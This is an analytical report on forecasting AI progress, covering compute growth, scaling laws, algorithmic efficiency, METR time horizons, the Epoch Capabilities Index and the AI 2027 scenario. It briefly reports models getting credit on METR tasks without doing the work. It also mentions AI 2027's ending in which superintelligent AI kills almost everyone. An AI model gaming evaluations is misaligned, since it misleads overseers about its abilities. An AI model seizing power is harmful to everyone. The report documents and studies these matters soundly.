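Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford it. The compute of the largest run was growing tenfold roughly every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. He assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP on one run, as it had on the Manhattan Project, which came to $200 billion. That is 20,000 times as much, or 4.3 tenfold steps, so the money would run out after

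4.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.9 years, or 4.3 × 1.39 ≈ 6 years.

A company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computation a further thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey stressed that these were upper limits on how long the trend could last. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a committee of Congress that he expected it to last another five years.

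Garfinkel questioned in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* whether fast growth in compute was a sign of fast progress ahead. If AI's improvement so far had taken much more compute than people thought, then each doubling of compute had produced less improvement than they thought. Such fast growth was also harder to sustain. He pointed out that people in other fields treat this pattern as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research budgets grow exponentially while the number of new drugs does not. He made an exception for the case where some fixed amount of compute is nearly enough for human-level AI, as the brain-based forecasts assume. In that case, faster growth does bring the date forward.

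*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), published in January 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that a petaflop/s-day cost about $450, based on Google's rates for renting its AI chips. If OpenAI's trend continued, the largest training run would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and by June 2026 it would cost more than US annual GDP. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would be delayed by only 11 months.

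They found a similar limit on the number of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of these chips for three years. If the actual supply were ten times their estimate, this would happen one year later.

### What happened after AlphaGo Zero

The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI described it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of mid-2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same unit, AlphaGo Zero used

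1,860 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

so compute grew about 3,100-fold between the two.

| From AlphaGo Zero to | Months | Doublings on OpenAI's trend | Growth on OpenAI's trend | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31 | 9 | about 550× | 2× |
| Grok 4 | 93 | 27 | about 170 million× | about 3,100× |

The measured growth to Grok 4 is 11.6 doublings, or one every eight months. The trend overshot by a factor of about 55,000.

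Part of this error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the trend line of its time. On Lohn and Musser's version of the line, the largest run at GPT-3's release should have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days. Continuing from there to July 2025 gives about 5 billion, still almost 900 times the actual 5.8 million. Farmer and Lafond's advice to extend a cost trend from its latest value would have made this forecast worse, since the latest value came from an exceptional project that nobody tried to outdo for several years.

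Carey, like Lohn and Musser, was right that the trend could not last. But cost probably did not end it, because growth stalled when the largest training runs still cost a few million dollars, years before the limits Carey had projected. Lohn and Musser also expected developers to rely less on compute and more on better algorithms. They estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost about $200 million. Within four years of that estimate, xAI had used 13 times as much compute on one model.

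Garfinkel had expected AI progress to slow once growth in training compute slowed, and people to be disappointed with how far AI had come by then. Compute growth did slow, but AI kept improving quickly. By his reasoning, each doubling of compute must therefore have produced more progress than the 2018 trend suggested.

Epoch AI's 2022 projection, by contrast, was too low. It gave a 75% weight to its most pessimistic scenario, in which fast growth would last about eight more years, and growth slowed gradually from the start in its formula. Its median for the largest training run of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the top of its range was 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than six times the median and over three times the top of the range. The error was much smaller than the error in OpenAI's trend, but it shows that a forecaster can also allow for a slowdown too early.

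Epoch AI later revised its 2022 figure of about 4x a year to between 4x and 5x. It now estimates in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, doubling every 5.2 months. The two runs above fit this range, since compute grew about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Including the years from 2017 to 2020 lowers the estimate to 2.8x a year, so any quoted growth rate for training compute should include its starting date.

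### Spending, chips and the length of runs

Epoch AI's latest rates for training compute, and for the spending and hardware behind it, are as follows:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
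| Length of a training run, since 2020 | 1.4× | 2 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, which closely matches the growth in compute, even though the figures cover different periods. Counted in doublings, higher spending supplied about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation one quarter, so the growth in training compute mainly reflects how much more companies were willing to spend. Moore's Law was different because chipmakers' growing research budgets made each component cheaper for everyone.

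Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. Lohn and Musser found almost no improvement between 2017 and 2021, when a new generation of Nvidia's chips offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the last. Developers gained speed mostly by using less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was again nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A growth rate measured in early 2024 would have been very different from one measured a year later.

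Shortages can also reverse the trend. Lohn and Musser report that excess demand in 2021 pushed GPU prices to two or three times retail. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year is an average since 2023, so even a sharp rise in chip or memory prices during 2026 would change it only slightly.

Developers spend the money on more chips and on using them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters of chips have probably been the main driver since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth over that period. However, a 1.4x annual increase in run length would account for only about a fifth of the doublings in a 5x annual trend.

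Longer runs will stop being worthwhile, however. A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and algorithms of that day. One who waits can use better ones, but has less time before the planned release. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate g, and the run lasts T years and has to finish by a fixed date. The useful computation is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

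which is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. (The 1.35x comes from Epoch AI's list of available chips, rather than from what buyers spent.) If run lengths keep growing at the current rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers did nothing else differently, growth in compute would then fall from 5x a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6x. They could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

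### Why developers expected compute to buy capability

OpenAI observed in 2018 that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned this observation into scaling laws for the prediction error of language models. This error measures how little probability a model gave, on average, to the word that actually came next. When developers divide compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the error falls approximately as

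error ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Doubling the compute lowers the error by only 3.4%, so halving the error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. At 5x growth a year, that takes between eight and nine years. The returns look poor, but they were regular enough for a developer to predict a large model's error from the measured errors of small models before paying to train it.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), they fitted

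error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is a floor that no model can go below, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Model size and data should grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

The revision had a big effect on forecasts. Lohn and Musser had used the 2020 formula to estimate the compute needed to train a model with 17.5 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same model would need roughly a thousand times as much compute as they estimated. Developers instead built smaller models and trained them on more text.

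Neither formula predicts what a model with a given error can do. The error is an average over all kinds of text, while a skill such as fixing software depends on a small part of it. Small improvements also have a larger effect on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A smooth fall in error can therefore produce a sudden rise in success, and forecasters cannot predict when that rise will happen without knowing how error relates to success rate. Researchers can usually measure this relationship only after some models have begun to succeed.

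### GPT-5 and the limits of counting compute

Developers can also improve a model's skills without a larger training run. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 (August 2025) very likely used less than GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models.

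Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had usually taken about 100 times as much compute as post-training, in which developers refine the pre-trained model. In 2024 researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

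OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and more training data than it had time to prepare. Its competitors were releasing better coding models, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model because larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls reports of this from late 2024, which the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm. The two explanations are compatible, since a company will move its money to post-training if that improves its models more.

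GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At 5x per year, the largest training runs would have grown 56-fold in that time. These figures are compatible because the models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch AI's series tracks the largest runs, so it has been a weaker guide to the best models since 2023.

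The series also counts only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so the company's total compute probably rose even as the training compute of its flagship model fell. It is also unclear whether a large model's compute should count when it writes the training text for a smaller one.

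Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth in post-training would then require larger runs overall. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, although a lack of good text or of post-training tasks might prevent this.

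### How fast algorithms improve

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic progress into effective compute, as in the corrected versions of Cotra's model. The compute part is fairly well known, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Researchers usually estimate it by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much less compute later developers needed to reach it.

| Performance level | Fall in compute needed | Equivalent per year |
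|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's image recognition | 25× in six years | 1.7× |
| Image recognition of a stronger network, ResNet-50 | 2× every 17 months | 1.6× |
| English–French translation | 61× in three years | 3.9× |
| AlphaGo Zero's Go play | 8× in one year | 8× |

The first row comes from Lohn and Musser and the others from OpenAI. Epoch AI uses 3x a year for language models, with a range of 2x to 6x. The fast rates come from short periods, in which a single invention can account for most of the gain. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, produced the 61-fold saving in translation. Extending that rate would mean assuming a comparable invention every three years.

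The result also depends on the scale at which researchers compare algorithms, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 2026 algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the measured gain would be only 2.5-fold.

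The larger figure suits a forecast in which compute keeps growing, because developers will use the new algorithms at the larger scale. The smaller one suits a forecast in which algorithms improve but compute stops growing. Davidson has heard rumours of 10x annual gains inside AI companies and guesses that they come from the first kind of comparison. He expects the difference to be small in practice, because he thinks companies compare models only a few months apart.

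Definitions also differ in which algorithmic improvements they count. The reasoning methods of 2024 don't count if researchers measure only pre-training error, but they count as a tenfold gain within about a year if researchers measure skill at coding or mathematics. A forecaster who adds the higher rate to a trend in test results would count the same improvement twice, because those results already include it.

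The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the remaining uncertainty about compute. If compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows 8x a year when algorithms improve 1.6x, 15x when they improve 3x, and 50x when they improve 10x. A thousandfold increase would take 3.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.8 at the fastest. Faster algorithmic progress also makes long training runs less attractive. If algorithms improve 10x a year, the formula above gives a best length of under five months instead of 8.6 months.

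### Power, chips, data and money up to 2030

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says that the growth in compute, costs and power appears set to continue through 2030.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) thought that effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used to train GPT-4. It expected that large technology companies could pay for this without government money or a breakthrough in chipmaking, but it was unsure about the timing.

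Existing and planned data centres allow a rough check on the trend. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the chips achieve a third of that for nine months, they can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 24 times as much as Grok 4 used. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would reach that level in mid-2027, about when a nine-month run begun in late 2026 would finish.

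After that, single sites start to fall behind the trend. Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A nine-month training run there would end in October 2028 with 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a third of what the trend requires by then. To keep up, developers would need to train across several sites, use less precise arithmetic or build data centres larger than Hyperion. The largest sites already draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. A site that will contribute to a run in 2029 therefore has to be under construction by early 2027.

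Money becomes a problem slightly later. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If costs keep growing 3.5x a year, a single run will pass Carey's $20 billion limit for a company in mid-2028 and his $200 billion limit for the US government in the spring of 2030, and will cost about $260 billion by mid-2030. Companies' total investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, but most of it pays for things other than a single training run. The trend could last until 2030 only if total investment kept rising fast or developers spent a much larger share of it on their largest runs.

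Chip supply is another reason to expect growth in training compute to slow. Training compute has been growing twice as fast as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Developers have made up the difference by running training for longer and by using a growing share of the world's AI chips. The leading developers can still increase their share, because others hold most AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to become much larger within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total supply, and speeding up chip production would take dramatic economic changes.

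Construction times are a further reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. Data centres and power plants costing $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three years. If training compute grows 5x a year, a developer facing a six-month delay has to order 2.2 times today's compute before seeing what today's models can do, and one facing a two-year delay has to order 25 times as much as today's. Investors who would fund the smaller order may well refuse the larger one, and if they wait for results first, growth slows even without a physical limit.

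How much growth slows depends on which limit applies. If developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips but total supply keeps growing at its present rate, training compute will grow 2.5x a year. If spending also levels off, training compute will grow only as fast as performance per dollar improves, about 1.5x a year. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes a little over four years at its present growth rate, seven and a half years at 2.5x a year and 17 years at 1.5x.

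## Task length and benchmark indices: the trends measured by METR and Epoch

The trend in training compute shows how large future models may be, but not what they will be able to do. METR and Epoch AI measure ability more directly. METR estimates time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both measures have grown faster since about 2024.

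### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a skilled person a few seconds and the longest more than a day. The method has five steps:

1. People with the right expertise attempt the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Where nobody succeeded, METR estimates a time.
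2. Each model attempts the same tasks several times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR fits its trend line to the horizons of the models that were the best at their release.

The fitted curve has the form

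odds of success = (h/t)^b,

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they equal 1 when t equals h.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, or it may work on the task all day and fail.

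People's times predict the models' results well. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the study, the models of early 2025 completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes. But the curve falls gently, so a model with a five-hour horizon still fails many much shorter tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points imply a b of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

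| Task length | Probability that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. So whether a new model looks like a big advance or no advance can depend on which success rate is used.

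### From seven months to less than four

In METR's March 2025 data, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 179 times as long, or 7.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in the middle of 2029. Kwa and colleagues first forecast month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, then moved that range about half a year earlier in a later version of their paper.

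In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which re-estimates the time horizons of 14 models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a time was wrong or a model could get credit without doing the work. These changes brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had only a small effect.

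| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For the models before 2023, both columns use horizons from the original tasks.)

Newer models improved faster than older ones on both sets of tasks, but the difference between the columns comes mainly from the change of tasks. The version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks and 3.5 minutes on the new ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the original tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. Between the same two models, the horizon therefore doubled every 6.2 months on the original tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones.

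METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The difference in doubling time is also within the margin of error. For models since 2023, the 95% interval ran from 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and from 107 to 161 days on the new ones.

One explanation for the faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Until then, developers can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute.

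METR updated its estimates again on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, again tenfold a year. They tested newer public models and also changed the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones and that some are more open-ended.

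A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not evidence that progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. A line fitted through several years of data would also barely change if progress had slowed in the last few months.

### Measurement at the top of the scale

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had actual human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest.

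METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, released two months before. But the interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the November rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein also warned readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

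Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warns in its public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

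The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects every task by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, though an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

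In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily at other task lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

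This may have exaggerated how fast models improved in 2023 and 2024, when the best horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 40. It does not explain the speed of 2025, when the best horizons were already above the easy stretch. Between February and November of that year, the best horizon on METR's newer tasks rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. The evidence is still thin, since the interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

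### When the trend would reach month-long tasks

A forecaster could start from the horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026. A month-long task takes 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 12 months, and at seven months per doubling it takes 24. A forecast at 80% success starts from a shorter horizon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours.

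| Starting point, spring 2026 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | 5.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

If the true 50% horizon in spring 2026 was 8 or 32 hours, the date moves by one doubling time, either 3.6 or 7 months. The choice of doubling time moves the date more, by a year at 50% success and a year and a half at 80%.

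Recent measurements fit the faster rate better. The horizon was 60 minutes in February 2025 and would have reached four hours by April 2026 if it had doubled every seven months. The measured horizon was 16 hours, two doublings longer. However, the seven-month rate comes from a longer record, and longer records gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. Their error formula also suggests that a forecast date only a year away will typically be off by about ten months.

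A few months of new data cannot show which growth rate is right. A time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would reach 32 hours by November at the slower rate and 62 hours at the faster one. These forecasts differ by a factor of about two, which is less than the error that the human completion times alone could introduce.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart depends on one set of tasks. The ECI draws on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which is difficult because they differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI solves this with a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values for which the formula

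expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

best matches the scores that models actually got.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 73%, and one at 170 would score 95%. Another ten points of capability would add only three percentage points to the score, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark and place it on the same scale, as long as some models have taken both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

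Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A newer estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

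Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster growth in three measures of ability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. The paper found no faster growth in WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models cannot use outside tools, but that test had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

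To convert the ECI into time horizons, forecasters compare the two measures for models that have both. Among the models METR had tested, Naam reports, about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Dividing five points by the yearly growth gives the doubling time:

| Growth in ECI | Points a year | Implied doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 7.5 months |
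| Since late 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| OpenAI's models since August 2025 | 16.4 | 3.7 months |

These doubling times are close to METR's own, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the five-point rule was derived from METR's horizons. The two measures have to agree on average for the models used to derive the rule. The conversion is most useful for models that METR has not tested, but nobody can check it for those models.

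Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied such a conversion to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The conversion also shows that the shape of a trend depends on the scale. The ECI rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, yet both describe the same models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do. If so, neither chart can show whether AI is improving "exponentially". Forecasters can still use either chart to predict when models will reach a given score, but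 they need separate evidence of what that score means for real work.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR looked for such evidence in its November update by adding tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that AI researchers use when they decide what to work on, so they are directly relevant to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research.

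A test on complete research projects had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team based at Princeton gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

Two rejections alone are weak evidence about the trend. If a model had a 16-hour horizon and its success rate fell as slowly with task length as that of Opus 4.5, it would complete about one month-long task in five. It would fail both of two such tasks nearly two thirds of the time, even if research were no harder than METR's tasks. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

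The agents' logs show that they proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and stopped with more than half the budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the paper and carried on in the same direction. Difficulty with long tasks would not necessarily cause these failures, so the agents seem to have lacked judgement as well.

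### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how well agents do the work their staff give them. OpenAI first published figures on this in September 2026 and extended them in November. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates gives a rough time horizon for this work. The calculation below uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

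| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's November figure but faster than the original doubling time of seven months. The 80% horizon barely changed. It is the weaker estimate because it extrapolates from data on tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes.

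Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real research tasks and 9 minutes for Google's, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. When he converts ECI scores instead, he gets about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). He had already raised OpenAI's 16-minute figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Without that adjustment, the gap at OpenAI would be even larger.

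Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It times people who are skilled in general but new to the task, and an expert in the area might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers know their own code well, so a task that METR would count as ten hours might take them one. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1. Naam knows about the tenfold difference and argues that the gaps he found go well beyond it.

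If these gaps stayed constant and task length doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag METR's trend by about a year and a half with factors of 33 and 41, or by six to seven months with factors of 3.3 and 4.1. But OpenAI's figures for 80% success support Naam's view that the gap is widening. At 50% success, it is widening much more slowly. An employer who can easily check an agent's work and try again may care most about the 50% figure, while one who has to rely on the first attempt will care more about the 80% figure. Google has published figures for only one period, so they cannot show whether its gap is growing.

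OpenAI warns that the rise in its success rates may also partly reflect changes in what its researchers choose to delegate. Success rates vary by type of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Even if researchers had moved a fifth of all delegated work from infrastructure to communication, the average would have risen by only about five percentage points. Shifts between these broad categories therefore cannot explain most of the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, though shifts within a category might explain more.

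The bias could run in either direction. If researchers learn which tasks suit agents and keep the rest for themselves, the success rate rises even if the models don't improve. If they give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the rate understates the improvement. Researchers also rarely delegate high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), so the figures cover little of the part of research where METR found models weakest. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by giving each new model the same sample of past research tasks, including some that its staff did not delegate.

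## AI 2027 and its revisions: from trends to dates

METR's time horizons were the starting point for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company and then the rest of its research, all during 2027. In the darker ending, as Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours recounts, AI is superintelligent by the end of that year and has killed almost everyone by 2030.

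When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later, though 2027 was among the most likely single years in their models. The group, now called the AI Futures Project, then moved its forecasts later. In November 2026 it returned to 2027, mainly because of a report on one company, Anthropic.

### How the 2025 forecast reached a date

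The forecast behind the scenario, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, concerned a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. The scenario puts this in March 2027. One of their two methods extended METR's trend in four steps:

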